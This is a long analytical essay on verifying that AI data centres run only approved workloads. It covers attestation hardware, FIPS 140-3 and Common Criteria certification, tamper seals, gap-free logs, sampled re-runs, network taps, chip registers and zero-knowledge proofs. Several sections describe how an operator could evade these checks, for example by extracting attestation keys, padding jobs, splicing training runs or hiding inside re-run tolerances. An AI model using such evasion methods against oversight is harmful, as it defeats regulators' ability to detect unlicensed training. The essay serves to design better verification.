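Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP (the current form of Secure Encrypted Virtualization) and Nvidia's confidential mode are designed to protect virtual machines from the host's software. Even an administrator who controls the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, should be unable to read or alter what is inside one. The vendors promise less protection against physical attack. AMD's threat model covers someone who removes the memory modules and reads them, but it excludes physical attacks on the memory of a running machine. Nvidia encrypts the link between CPU and GPU but leaves the memory inside the H100's package unencrypted because it considers connections within a package hard to reach.

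| What the owner might do | Chip makers' threat models | What a regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Install a malicious hypervisor | Covered | Protection |
| Record traffic between CPU and GPU | Covered | Protection |
| Interfere physically with a running machine | Excluded or only partly covered | Protection, or a reliable sign that it happened |
| Refuse to start the machine or send a report | Excluded | A legal consequence for silence |
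| Run a prohibited workload inside the TEE | Not a threat, since the customer decides what to run | The main concern |

Hardware cannot force an owner to produce a report. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume that a party has broken the rules if it refuses to cooperate, and suggest that an agreement could also make refusal a violation. The last row of the table shows a harder problem, because a prohibited training run gets the same privacy as a hospital's records unless the regulator has approved the software that starts it.

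Researchers with physical access to servers have obtained attestation keys from current hardware. Intel and AMD replied that such attacks fall outside their published threat models, and Nvidia pointed to physical controls around the machine as a further protection. These are fair answers for a cloud customer, because large cloud companies guard their buildings and have a reputation to lose. At the example site, however, the suspect employs the guards, so physical controls can't be relied on to prevent tampering.

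If the verifier accepts any genuine key, a single stolen one could sign for all 1,250 servers at the site. If it holds an inventory and expects a report from each listed key, the owner needs a separate key for every machine whose work it wants to hide. Stealing hundreds of keys would take laboratory work that several employees would probably know about, which is a much greater risk for a company than editing a log. Attestation from today's hardware is therefore useful against a licensed company with a lot to lose. Where the owner is a state, Baker and colleagues expect that it could circumvent checks built into chips until research and engineering advance substantially.

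### What FIPS 140-3 tests

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for hardware and software that protects cryptographic keys. It applies to a "cryptographic module", which Thales' *FIPS 140 certifications* describes as all the hardware, software and firmware within a specified boundary that perform cryptographic operations. The module may be a chip, a card inside a server or a software library, and need not be the product the customer buys. ISO/IEC 19790 contains the requirements, and for each one ISO/IEC 24759 specifies what the vendor must submit and what the laboratory must do to test it.

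The requirements cover eleven areas, including authentication, key management, self-tests and physical security. A laboratory gives the module a level from 1 to 4 in each area that applies, and the lowest becomes the overall level. A module's physical security can therefore have a higher level than the module overall. Apple's Secure Key Store, for example, appears in NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) as "SL2/PHY3", presumably Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security.

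| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Opaque coatings, seals or locks, so that tampering leaves visible evidence |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating, and circuits that erase the keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys at once, with protection against induced faults |

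Tamper response begins at Level 3, but only for modules with a cover or door. A single chip has neither, and can reach Level 3 with a hard, opaque coating. A regulator who wants an accelerator to erase its keys when attacked would have to require that in addition to Level 3.

The standard also assumes that the module's owner is honest. The module's authorised users include a "crypto officer", normally an employee of the owner, who sets up the module and manages its keys. Level 2 can help the owner find out whether a thief or a visitor has tampered with the device. If the owner tampers with it, a broken seal is evidence only if someone else inspects it.

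According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3* page, the major change from the previous version is a set of requirements on non-invasive attacks, in which someone learns a key from a module's power consumption or emissions without opening it. An owner can take such measurements for as long as they like. But when NIST issued its companion document on these attacks in 2020, it had not approved any tests, and vendors have commonly marked this area as not applicable.

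FIPS 140-3 applies the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 and the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 24759, which NIST can modify through its SP 800-140 series (Federal Register, 2019). ISO and IEC have since published new editions of both, as the test laboratory atsec announced in *The Publication of ISO/IEC 19790:2025 and ISO/IEC 24759:2025*, but NIST's *Transition to FIPS 140-3* still lists the older ones. Two laboratories could therefore test the same chip against "ISO/IEC 19790" and apply different requirements, so a licence condition should specify the edition year.

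Certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, are now of little use for new purchases. Under NIST's advance schedule, US and Canadian agencies could rely on them until 21 September 2026. The certificates would then move to a historical list, and agencies could use the modules only in existing systems. Many servers contain older components with such certificates, so a rule that required only "FIPS 140 validation" would leave it unclear whether those servers still qualified.

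### Certificates for AI hardware

One major AI accelerator, Nvidia's H100, has a FIPS 140-3 Level 2 certificate, number 5446, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia with the process. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* page dates certificate 5445 to 28 July 2026 and certificate 5461 to 5 August, so NIST probably issued the H100's between those days. The GPU had been under test since 22 February 2024, according to the *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* from sec-certs, a site that tracks security certificates. The process took about 29 months, and Nvidia was selling the next generation, Blackwell, well before it ended.

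Level 2 requires the H100 to show evidence of tampering but not to respond to it. Corsec names the module as the H100 GPU but does not describe its boundary, which the vendor defines in a public document called a security policy. Before relying on certificate 5446, a regulator would need to check in Nvidia's policy whether the boundary encloses the whole GPU or only its security processors, and which firmware version the laboratory tested.

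The version matters because NIST (2025) allows a product to carry the FIPS label only while it uses the validated version of the module. If Nvidia fixed a flaw in the H100's security firmware, a regulator that keeps a list of minimum firmware versions would want the site to install the fix immediately, but the site would then be running a version that the certificate does not cover. The regulator would have to decide in advance whether the fix or the certificate takes precedence, and a patched chip without a current certificate seems the safer choice.

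Other certificates may follow, though perhaps not for accelerators. Nvidia's "Vera PSC Cryptographic Module" entered NIST's queue on 21 August 2026 and was still under review on 6 November, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026). The Platform Security Controller (PSC) is the embedded security engine in some Nvidia devices, and Vera is the CPU that Nvidia pairs with its Rubin GPUs. The module was not among the 174 that NIST listed on 23 November. NIST may have validated it, or Nvidia may have asked NIST to hide it, since the list leaves out nine modules.

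NIST's *IUT List* (2026), which covers modules still at the laboratories, had no entries from Nvidia on 28 November. AMD had one, for Versal ACAP, a programmable chip rather than one of the Instinct accelerators that compete with Nvidia's H100. Intel's entries included modules for its PC processors. NIST offers the list as a marketing service to vendors, so a missing name is only weak evidence that nobody is testing the product.

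### Why a validated module does not validate the report

Suppose a GPU contains a security processor with a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 certificate, and the certificate covers only that processor. The GPU answers a verifier's challenge as follows.

1. Firmware outside the boundary hashes the driver and gets h.
2. The same firmware reads a setting that records whether confidential mode is on.
3. It joins h, the setting and the verifier's random number n into a message m, and passes m to the security processor.
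4. The security processor computes s = Sign(sk, m) and returns s.

The laboratory has tested step 4, checking that the signature algorithm gives correct results, that the private key sk never leaves the processor unprotected, and that the processor runs its self-tests. Suppose a bug in step 1 makes the firmware return the hash from the previous start-up instead of computing a new one. If the owner then loads a doctored driver, m contains the hash of the clean driver. The security processor signs m correctly, the signature verifies, and the certificate remains valid, but the report is false.

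A wider boundary would help only partly. If the module were the entire GPU, the laboratory would also check the integrity of the firmware that runs in steps 1 to 3. But FIPS 140-3 does not require an attestation report to be true or complete. A GPU that accurately reported only three of its ten firmware components could pass every test, just as it could conform to the SPDM standard.

### Common Criteria and the strength of the attacker

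The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, can cover what FIPS 140-3 leaves out, because a vendor or a regulator can write the security claims to be tested. The current edition dates from 2022, as does the current edition of ISO/IEC 18045, the companion standard on how to carry out evaluations. The vendor describes the product, the threats it faces and its security functions in a "security target", and a laboratory checks the product against that description. Buyers who want comparable products can first write a "protection profile", a reusable set of threats and requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls or smart cards.

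Evaluations carry a label from EAL1 to EAL7, which measures how deeply the product was examined, not how strong it is. Evaluators assess strength in a separate vulnerability analysis, where they try to break the product and estimate how capable an attacker would have to be. ISO/IEC 18045 describes a points system for this estimate. The table applies it to an invented attack that takes one expert up to a month with specialised equipment, carried out first inside a cloud company's guarded data centre and then by the owner.

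| Factor | Intruder in a guarded data centre | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Time: up to one month | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise: one expert | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product: public | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the hardware | 10 (difficult) | 0 (unlimited) |
| Equipment: specialised | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 14 |

An attack that scores 20 to 24 points requires "high" attack potential, and one that scores 14 to 19 requires "moderate". If a chip must withstand moderate attackers, the same chip would pass if the evaluators assumed it was in a guarded building and fail if they assumed its owner was the attacker. A certificate is therefore of little use to a regulator who has not read the assumptions behind it.

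Some chips do pass evaluations of their resistance to attack by the people who hold them. For example, a bank card's holder might profit from copying it, and the usual protection profile for smart-card chips requires resistance to high attack potential. The Trusted Computing Group also has a protection profile for TPMs, which adds a strength requirement missing from ISO/IEC 11889. But a smart-card chip is tiny and has one job, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors and several processors that share responsibility for security. A maker could protect the attestation key by keeping it in a separate chip of smart-card quality, but the GPU would still have to send its measurements to that chip, and the owner could attack the connection.

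Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well AI chips resist attack. Nvidia lists the protections it has added over several generations, including encrypted firmware, countermeasures against fault injection (forcing a chip into errors that weaken its security) and, in the H100's generation, a root of trust on the chip. The list does not include how much effort each would withstand. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that the system's proprietary design and the scarcity of detailed specifications hamper outside researchers. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to reconstruct the architecture before they could examine its security. A Common Criteria evaluation could avoid this problem because the vendor can show the laboratory design documents and source code under a confidentiality agreement, though the public would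 then have to trust the laboratory's judgement instead of Nvidia's.

### Seals and inspections

Current hardware may not withstand tampering by its owner, so a regulator could control access to it. Inspectors could seal each server on delivery and return to check the seals. Ruiloba Portilla mentions tamper-evident cameras, which inspectors would also have to check on site. The H100's Level 2 certificate is of some use here because it covers tamper evidence, which inspectors look for.

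The regulator could inspect a random sample of servers instead of all of them. If the owner had tampered with a tenth of the 1,250 servers, a sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered server. Those 125 servers hold 1,000 accelerators, which could perform 1.3×10^24 operations in March at the speed assumed for the site, about an eighth of the EU's training threshold. To pass the threshold within the month, the owner would need about three quarters of the site, and a random sample of three servers would then have a 98% chance of including an altered one. The owner could also reach the threshold in eight months with the same 125 servers, so the regulator would need to choose the sample size according to how much hidden computing it could tolerate over a year. For a 95% chance of catching tampering with only 13 servers, it would need to inspect about 257.

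These figures assume that tampering leaves a mark and that inspectors recognise it. They also assume that the owner cannot repair the seals before the inspectors arrive or predict which servers they will choose.

Maintenance is a practical obstacle to sealing servers. Technicians in the largest AI data centres replace failed hardware every day, so they would constantly be breaking seals. If an enclosure erased its keys when opened, a server could no longer attest after a technician replaced a fan. Designers could seal only the board that carries the accelerators and leave fans, disks and power supplies outside the seal. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design and manufacture.

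Participants in NIST's January workshop recommended tiers of assurance, and a regulator could base the tiers on how much harm a site could do. Today's chips, sealed servers and a few random visits a year might be enough for a small inference site. A site that could exceed a training threshold within a month might need permanent cameras and hardware that responds to tampering.

In agreements between rival states, each side may distrust chips made by the other's companies. Baker and colleagues propose open-source designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing that experts from all sides could vet, and a method of checking a scanned chip against its published design. Leading AI chips would have to use those designs, and insecure chips already in use might need replacing. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices that engineers could attach to existing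 chips, such as network taps vetted by both sides. An owner who had extracted the chips' keys would still have to make forged reports match the traffic the taps recorded.

### What a protection profile for accelerators would contain

The closest existing profile is probably Common Criteria's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms*. It covers the hardware and firmware that host a tenant's software, usually an operating system or a virtualisation system. Its core requirements are protected firmware and a check of the firmware's integrity at start-up. Whether it requires protection against physical tampering depends on the use case, so conformity to the profile does not by itself show that a platform resists tampering by its owner. A profile for attesting AI accelerators would need at least the following.

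- A boundary that encloses the path from measurement to signature. It should include the GPU's memory, its security processors and the firmware that compiles the report. The CPU's TEE, which supplies the evidence about the job, would need a matching profile.
- The owner as an attacker. Profiles for servers commonly assume a trustworthy administrator and a guarded room, and this one would have to drop both assumptions.
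- A stated attack potential, with unlimited access to the hardware. "Moderate" might be enough for companies under domestic law. Rival states would presumably want "high", which no maker has shown that a large accelerator can reach.
- Requirements on the truth of the report. The profile should name the firmware components and settings that must appear in it, and evaluators should try to make the chip sign a false one.
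- Tamper response for the attestation key, with a procedure for repairing and re-certifying a chip after a false alarm.
- Security at the factory where the maker certifies each chip's key.
- A quick way to re-evaluate changed firmware, so that sites do not have to choose between a patched chip and a certified one.

The profile should leave out the list of approved workloads, which will change far more often than the hardware. An evaluator can test whether a chip reports a model's hash correctly without knowing which models the regulator permits.

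Even a good profile could arrive too late for each generation of chips. The H100 spent more than two years in a process that examined only its cryptography, and a full evaluation of whether it resists a determined owner would probably take at least as long. Makers could shorten this by using the same security controller for several generations, so that laboratories evaluate it once and then do a smaller check of how each new chip uses it. Nvidia's separate submission of the Vera security controller would fit that approach, but the boundary problem would remain for everything outside the controller.

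## Showing that nothing else ran

Suppose the operator of the example site serves approved models on 9,000 accelerators and trains an unlicensed model on the other 1,000. All month it sends the regulator genuine reports from the 9,000. Every signature verifies and every hash is on the approved list, yet the claim about March is false. The operator only had to omit the other 1,000 accelerators from its reports, without stealing a key or opening a server.

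The fifth premise is therefore that the evidence covers everything the hardware did. A signed report is evidence only for what it mentions. A regulator can learn something from a missing report only if it knows the report should exist, so it needs to know how many chips there are and account for every hour of each chip's time. Baker and colleagues, in a study of agreements between states, distinguish undeclared jobs on declared clusters from undeclared clusters. It helps to treat a lack of reports as a separate gap, because a chip that reports nothing may be broken, switched off or running a workload.

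| Gap | Example | What the regulator would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported jobs on declared chips | A server reports a chatbot and also runs training code | Everything the chip executed |
| Time without evidence | 400 accelerators go silent for nine days, and the operator says they were under repair | Whether a silent chip was idle |
| Undeclared chips | A second hall holds 1,000 more accelerators | How many chips the operator has, and where |

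A careful cheater will choose the least guarded gap, so Baker and colleagues estimate the overall chance of catching a violation as roughly the chance at the weakest point. They also warn that small violations in several places can add up to a large one, so they suggest a stricter threshold for each part than for the whole.

### Hardware that refuses unsigned workloads

If a chip cannot run unapproved work, the regulator doesn't need a full record of what it ran. Baker and colleagues call such a chip "compliance-locked". One way to build the lock is offline licensing, in which the chip periodically needs a new signed licence and slows down or stops without one. The regulator issues the next licence only after seeing acceptable records for the last period.

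Petrie and Aarne (2025) give the most detailed design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They would give each accelerator a "guarantee processor", a small open-source chip that checks the accelerator's work against a set of rules, and put both inside a protective enclosure. In the version they consider most robust, data enter and leave the accelerator through the guarantee processor, which would perhaps replace its network card, so the guarantee processor does not have to rely on the accelerator's own reports of its work. The rules can be updated only if enough of a named group of stakeholders approve.

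A lock supports the claim that nothing else ran only if it covers all the work. A lock that checks program signatures has the same problem as a list of hashes, since a signed Python interpreter will run any script. The lock also has to resist tampering by the hardware's owner. Petrie and Aarne think that visible signs of tampering are enough when a developer makes a claim about the past. A promise about future use needs an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can get around the rules.

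The main political objection is that whoever signs the licences can shut the chips down, a power that a state is unlikely to accept in a rival's hands. Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also describe a weaker arrangement in which a few of the operator's own chips grant the licences and the regulator watches all communication with them, so it knows which chips are running but cannot stop them.

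### Logs without gaps

Most accelerators in service have no such lock, so the regulator would have to rely on records. A log that shows its own gaps could work as follows.

1. When a job starts or stops, the system software writes an entry with a serial number, the time, the job's hashes and the hash of the previous entry.
2. The chip signs the entry and raises a counter in storage that can only count upwards, such as a row of fuses.
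3. The regulator sends a random number, and the chip returns the counter's value and the random number under its signature.
4. If the value is 57, the operator must produce 57 entries that link together.

A deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbering, and an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. Baker and colleagues also describe a version for chips without suitable storage. The regulator gives the chip a password at start-up, and the chip keeps it only in memory. If the chip can still return the password at the end of March, it has not lost power, and its log should be intact.

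The counter shows that nobody removed an entry, but not that the software wrote one for every job. An operator could restart a chip with different firmware, train on it for a week and then restore the logging firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that advances on every clock cycle in which the chip runs without approved firmware, though chips that lack this counter would presumably need replacing. For clusters that mix logging chips with chips that keep no log, they propose that each chip work only with neighbours that present a certificate for the logging software.

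The regulator also needs a rule for downtime, because large clusters have failures every day. If each accelerator at the example site may be silent for nine hours a month without explanation, the unexplained time adds up to 90,000 accelerator-hours a month, or about 1.2% of the total. At the speed assumed for the site, that is enough for 1.6×10^23 operations a month, so an operator who used all of it for hidden training would take about five years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. A modest allowance is therefore tolerable when the concern is large training runs.

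### Re-running a sample

Once every accelerator-hour has a record, an operator who ran something else must have a false record for that time. The regulator can then look for false records, which is much easier than looking for missing ones. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that its author posted on a web forum in 2026, proposes a way to check the records without showing the regulator any confidential data.

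1. Devices on the network cables hash the traffic in and out of the servers and send only the hashes to the regulator.
2. The operator keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce them, together with a list of the jobs they belong to.
3. Later, the regulator picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator loads the matching data into an isolated room at the data centre, which holds at least three computers. The operator trusts one, the regulator trusts another, and a third party supplies the last.
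5. Each computer checks the data against the hashes and runs the job again. Only a short verdict leaves the room, and only if the computers agree.

The operator commits to its records before it knows which ones the regulator will pick. If a fraction f of them is false and the regulator checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. With f = 1 in 10,000, 300 checks give only a 3% chance, and the regulator needs about 30,000 for 95%. The formula does not depend on the total number of records, so a site ten times larger needs no more checks for the same f.

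| Share of false records | Accelerator-hours in March | Operations | Chance with 300 checks | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 744 | 1.3×10^21 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1% | 74,400 | 1.3×10^23 | 95% | 299 |
| 10% | 744,000 | 1.3×10^24 | nearly 100% | 29 |

At this site, one record in 10,000 equals a single accelerator working all month, which is too little to matter to a regulator concerned with large training runs. Hiding a run that passed the EU's threshold within the month would require falsifying most of the records, so it would be as easy to catch as tampering with most of the servers. Sampling is much weaker against rare misuse of an approved model. One session of writing malware takes minutes, and 30,000 checks would almost certainly miss it.

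The formula also assumes that the regulator samples by accelerator time, not by record. Otherwise, an operator could put a week of hidden work into one record and split its honest work into millions, so a random record would almost never contain the hidden work. The regulator should therefore pick a random accelerator and a random hour, and ask for the record that covers them.

A developer's record may be false even if a re-run matches it, and Baker and colleagues describe several ways to cheat the check. A developer could submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with numbers computed earlier and hidden in the data. It could also join pieces of different training runs into one record, so that only the joins are false and a small sample will miss them. Choi and colleagues, whose research Baker and colleagues summarise, counter these tricks by requiring random starting weights and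 a random data order that the verifier can check. They also test whether each saved copy of the model has memorised the data it was trained on last, as it would in real training. Baker and colleagues consider these defences strong, but note that experiments with them have been limited and that nobody has proved that other tricks are impossible.

Padding matters most for completeness. A developer pads a job by declaring useless calculations, skipping them, and using the time saved for something else. A re-run gives the right answer, since the useless calculations don't affect it, but the original job took less time than the record claims. Baker and colleagues suggest using a compiler and an AI model to search declared code for wasted work. They expect padding to be the hardest to counter of the ways they list to inflate declared computing.

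### When the second run gives a different answer

Two runs of the same job can give different results even without tampering, because computers round their numbers and rounding makes the order of addition matter. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 leaves 1000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1000 and rounds 1008 to 1010. An accelerator adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on which part of the chip finishes first. In a language model, a tiny difference can tip the choice between two almost equally likely words, after which the two texts diverge.

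Other differences come from the way developers run models. Many programs choose words partly at random. Some models send each request to one of several internal sub-networks, and the choice can depend on which other requests the server is handling.

If the regulator accepts only exact matches, it will accuse honest operators. If it accepts near matches, an operator can hide small changes within the tolerance. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5% of honest records fail the re-run. In 300 checks a month, an honest operator would have one or two failures on average. A regulator that raises an alarm at four or more failures would accuse that operator in about one month in fifteen. It would catch an operator with 1% false records only 66% of the time, compared with 95% if honest records never failed and a single failure raised the alarm.

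The best remedy is to remove the differences. According to the 2026 draft, a computer can reproduce inference exactly given the chip model, the precise weights, the software versions, the way the job was divided among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number to log. Baker and colleagues also conclude that reproducing inference exactly looks feasible.

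A commenter on the draft objected that exact repetition would be burdensome, since every part of the software must support it at once, including closed vendor code, and any update can silently break it. The commenter added that enforcing it across a whole fleet would slow honest and forbidden work alike, and that developers would respond by moving serious work to unmonitored hardware. The author replied that common inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that developers have their own reasons to want this. The commenter conceded the point for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the steps before it and, the commenter argued, there is no way to check a sample that takes little compute.

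A verifier can check part of a training run by starting from a saved copy of the model and re-running the work up to the next saved copy. The computing this takes depends heavily on how often the developer saves. For inference, re-running 300 accelerator-hours adds 0.004% to the site's computing for the month. But if one training job fills all 10,000 accelerators and the developer saves it every hour, 300 checks mean re-running 300 of the month's 744 hours, or 40% of all the work. Saving every minute would cut this to 0.7%, but writing out a large model that often would add overhead. The regulator could instead accept fewer checks, which would still reveal if a large share of the reported work were false.

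The commenter also objects to the draft's argument about deterrence, which is that a cheat who wants to stay hidden has to succeed every time, while the regulator needs to catch it only once. That works only if a failed check means cheating. When false alarms are common, a cheat can keep its failed checks within the normal rate and wait for the regulator to get used to ignoring them. The draft does not settle how the two sides should tell a fault from a violation, and this seems a more serious weakness than the resources needed to repeat inference.

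### Watching the network and the power supply

Instruments outside the chips can show whether an accelerator that reported nothing was idle, or whether a declared job was as large as stated. One such instrument is a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable. Baker and colleagues estimate that each tap between servers would copy around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so a tap has to sample or process the data as they pass. They call it "an unsolved problem" to determine from the captured data that a cluster ran only the declared job.

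The 2026 draft avoids much of this by tapping only the slower links that carry users' requests and the models' answers. It divides an inference site into groups of a few hundred accelerators and does not tap the fast connections within each group. Everything that leaves a group should then be reproducible from what went in. This would also limit hidden training, because a large run would normally have to send data between groups. A group of 400 accelerators working alone would need about 19 months to perform 10^25 operations. A site licensed for training is harder to monitor, because the taps would have to cover the fast connections too.

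Taps also conflict with confidential computing. If the accelerators encrypt their traffic to each other, which chip makers advertise as protection, the tap records only unreadable data. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing the keys to a few chips that the operator supervises, or leaving encryption off in normal operation, but either choice weakens the protection the customers wanted. The operator could also send data without using the cables, for example by modulating the power supply. According to the draft, it is realistic to hold such hidden channels below a few kilobits a second, but not to remove them.

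Electricity meters are simpler. If the operator says that a server was under repair and the meter shows it drawing full power, the regulator has a good question to ask. Baker and colleagues want to go further and use sensors to account for all the computing at a site. One of their methods estimates how many accelerator-hours the declared jobs should have taken:

hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation),

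where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Say the example site declares 10^25 operations for March, and its chips have a peak of 10^15 a second. At 50% utilisation the declared work takes 5.6 million accelerator-hours, which leaves 1.9 million without an explanation. But if the operator's code achieved only 37%, the declared work fills the month exactly. Utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90% depending on the job, according to Baker and colleagues, so the regulator would need a good model of each job to know which story is true.

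Power draw is of limited use because it depends on the kind of arithmetic, the traffic to memory and the weather. Meta saw the speed of one training run vary by 1–2% with the time of day. If the regulator's estimate for the example site were uncertain by 10%, an operator could hide as much work as 125 tampered servers could do, enough to pass the EU's threshold within a year. Baker and colleagues accept that such methods suit rules for which a small share of undeclared computing does little harm.

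### Chips that nobody declared

None of these instruments helps if the hidden work happens in another building. A register of chips would list each accelerator's identity, owner and location from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors would visit a random sample to confirm the entries. The regulator would have to reconstruct the history of hardware already sold.

A hidden site with only 634 accelerators, or about 80 servers, could perform 10^25 operations in a year at the speed assumed for the example site. That is below the scale Baker and colleagues set out to verify, thousands of chips over several months. Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 million or more H100 accelerators in 2024, so 634 missing ones would be about one in 2,400. By the same formula as before, inspectors would have to check about 7,100 randomly chosen chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing from its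 registered location. A government could do this, though some chips will be missing for innocent reasons such as theft or unrecorded scrapping.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), conservatively assume that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so satellite images of big buildings would not be enough. To find undeclared sites, they rely largely on what states can learn for themselves, including through intelligence work. A commenter on the 2026 draft similarly objected that a scheme for monitored data centres fails if a government can build others in secret. The author agreed, but left the problem out of the draft as a matter for politics more than engineering.

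Baker and colleagues also suggest that inspectors could check a building's plans and visit during construction to rule out hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear facilities. Suppliers of cooling and power equipment could disclose their sales. Baker and colleagues put the most emphasis on information from staff. The published paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and the one on Google's Gemini 1,254, and a hidden project would also need builders, technicians and accountants. A regulator could reward employees who report violations, and interview staff regularly so that talking to it does not single anyone out. This approach is weaker if an operator needs only a few loyal people, and they expect AI to reduce the number of engineers that a project requires.

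### How soon this could work

The proposals differ in how much time they allow for building and testing.

| Source | What it considers possible | When |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Six largely independent layers of checks: features inside chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence | The three layers based on people need little preparation; a state could probably get around the other three until research advances substantially |
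| Harack and colleagues | Verified rules on computing in data centres | Not today, but within five years of serious effort |
| Petrie and Aarne | A guarantee processor and enclosure for each accelerator | A design goal of 2027 |
| *A system overview* | Network taps and re-running in an isolated room | A design requirement of weeks or months to deploy |

The dates in the last two rows are targets, not forecasts. Petrie and Aarne estimate that makers would need one to four years to build the new parts into all leading accelerators, and that older chips would stop mattering for the most advanced models 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If a maker had started when the proposal appeared in April 2025, the total of 3.7 to 7.9 years would end between late 2028 and early 2033. The 2027 goal therefore depends on adding devices to existing accelerators or changing their firmware, which is only as secure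 as the chip it runs on.

Harack and colleagues are also more hopeful about separate devices than about new features inside chips. They think a focused effort could design, build and install such devices in as little as several months, because the devices do simple jobs and older factories can make them. But they say many questions about the cost and difficulty of the network approach remain unanswered. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* relies on components that already exist, but its list of open problems includes a device to strip hidden signals from network traffic, which nobody has built in the tamper-resistant form that a treaty would need. The goal is to keep the system's cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Petrie and Aarne guess that 5% would be acceptable if regulations demanded it.

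All these estimates depend on someone paying for the work. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the technical problems on their list were receiving little or no attention. They could identify $4.1 million in grants for 2024 and a further $2–10 million announced for 2025.

### What logging and inventory standards cover

None of the NIST and ISO documents described so far requires a record of everything a machine ran. Another may, since the two bodies publish so many. The obvious places to look are standards for transparency logs, audit logging and inventories, each of which covers part of the problem.

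The IETF has a working group on transparency logs called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). Under its architecture, an issuer signs a statement, for instance that a certain build produced a certain file, and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to an append-only log, and returns a receipt proving that the log contains it. The operator of the example site could register its workload records this way every hour, and could not later change, withdraw or backdate them. But the service logs only what issuers submit, so a job that the operator never reported would not appear in the log.

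NIST's SP 800-53 has a family of controls for audit logs. Control AU-2 has an organisation choose which types of event to log, AU-12 has its systems produce the records, and AU-9 protects them from tampering. AU-5 requires an alert when logging fails, and an optional addition shuts the system down, which comes close to the rule a regulator would want, that no work runs without a log. However, the organisation sets the details of these controls, and the alert goes to its own staff. The controls help a company find an intruder or a careless employee, on the assumption that the company wants the log to be complete. A regulator could reuse them by setting the details itself, for example by requiring an entry for every job on every accelerator and an alert to its own office, but it would still need hardware that the operator could not bypass. ISO/IEC 27001 also includes a control on logging that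 leaves the organisation to decide what to record.

Inventory controls come closer in wording. Control CM-8 in SP 800-53 calls for a list of all components within the system, but the organisation draws the system's boundary, so the list can leave out a second data hall outside that boundary and still be complete. ISO/IEC 27001 calls for an inventory of assets on similar terms. To find the second hall, a regulator would have to trace each accelerator from the chip makers' sales records, which neither control asks makers to provide.

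## Proving a computation by mathematics instead of trusted hardware

A chip signs attestation evidence with a key it holds, so an owner who extracts the key can forge the evidence. A cryptographic proof of a computation does not depend on such a key. The server sends its answer with a proof file, which it could in practice produce only if the registered model gives that answer to that prompt. Anyone can check the file on an ordinary processor without the model. If the file reveals nothing else about the model, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

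### One matrix multiplication

Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication. Suppose a server holds a weight matrix W with rows (2, 3) and (5, 7), and a user's input is a matrix X with rows (1, 4) and (6, 2). The server claims that the product WX is Y, with rows (20, 14) and (47, 34). This claim consists of four equations, such as 2×1 + 3×6 = 20. A regulator wants to check them without seeing W. The arithmetic below keeps only the remainder after division by 97.

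1. Before any request arrives, the server publishes a commitment to W, a hash that prevents it from switching to different weights later.
2. The server sends Y. The regulator replies with random multipliers, (4, 9) for the rows and (10, 3) for the columns, which merge the four equations into one. Y becomes 4×(20×10 + 14×3) + 9×(47×10 + 34×3) = 6116, with remainder 5. W becomes the pair (53, 75) and X becomes (22, 66). If Y is right, 53×22 + 75×66 must also have remainder 5.
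3. The server draws a straight line through each pair, 53 + 22t and 22 + 44t, multiplies the two lines and sends the product, g(t) = 2 + 3t + 95t². The regulator checks that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 3 = 5.
4. The regulator picks a random t, say 20, and computes g(20) = 38. At t = 20 the lines have the values 8 and 29, and 8×29 = 232, which has remainder 38.
5. The regulator computes the 29 itself from X. The 8 depends on W, so the server sends a further proof that the committed weights combine to give 8.

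If the server had claimed 15 instead of 14 in Y, the sum in step 2 would have been 17. The true g would then fail step 3, and a false g can match the true one at no more than two of the 97 possible values of t. For a matrix with 4,096 columns, step 3 runs 12 times, halving the lists each time. In a full model, X is usually the output of the previous layer, so the 29 becomes a claim about that layer, which is checked in turn, and so on back to the prompt.

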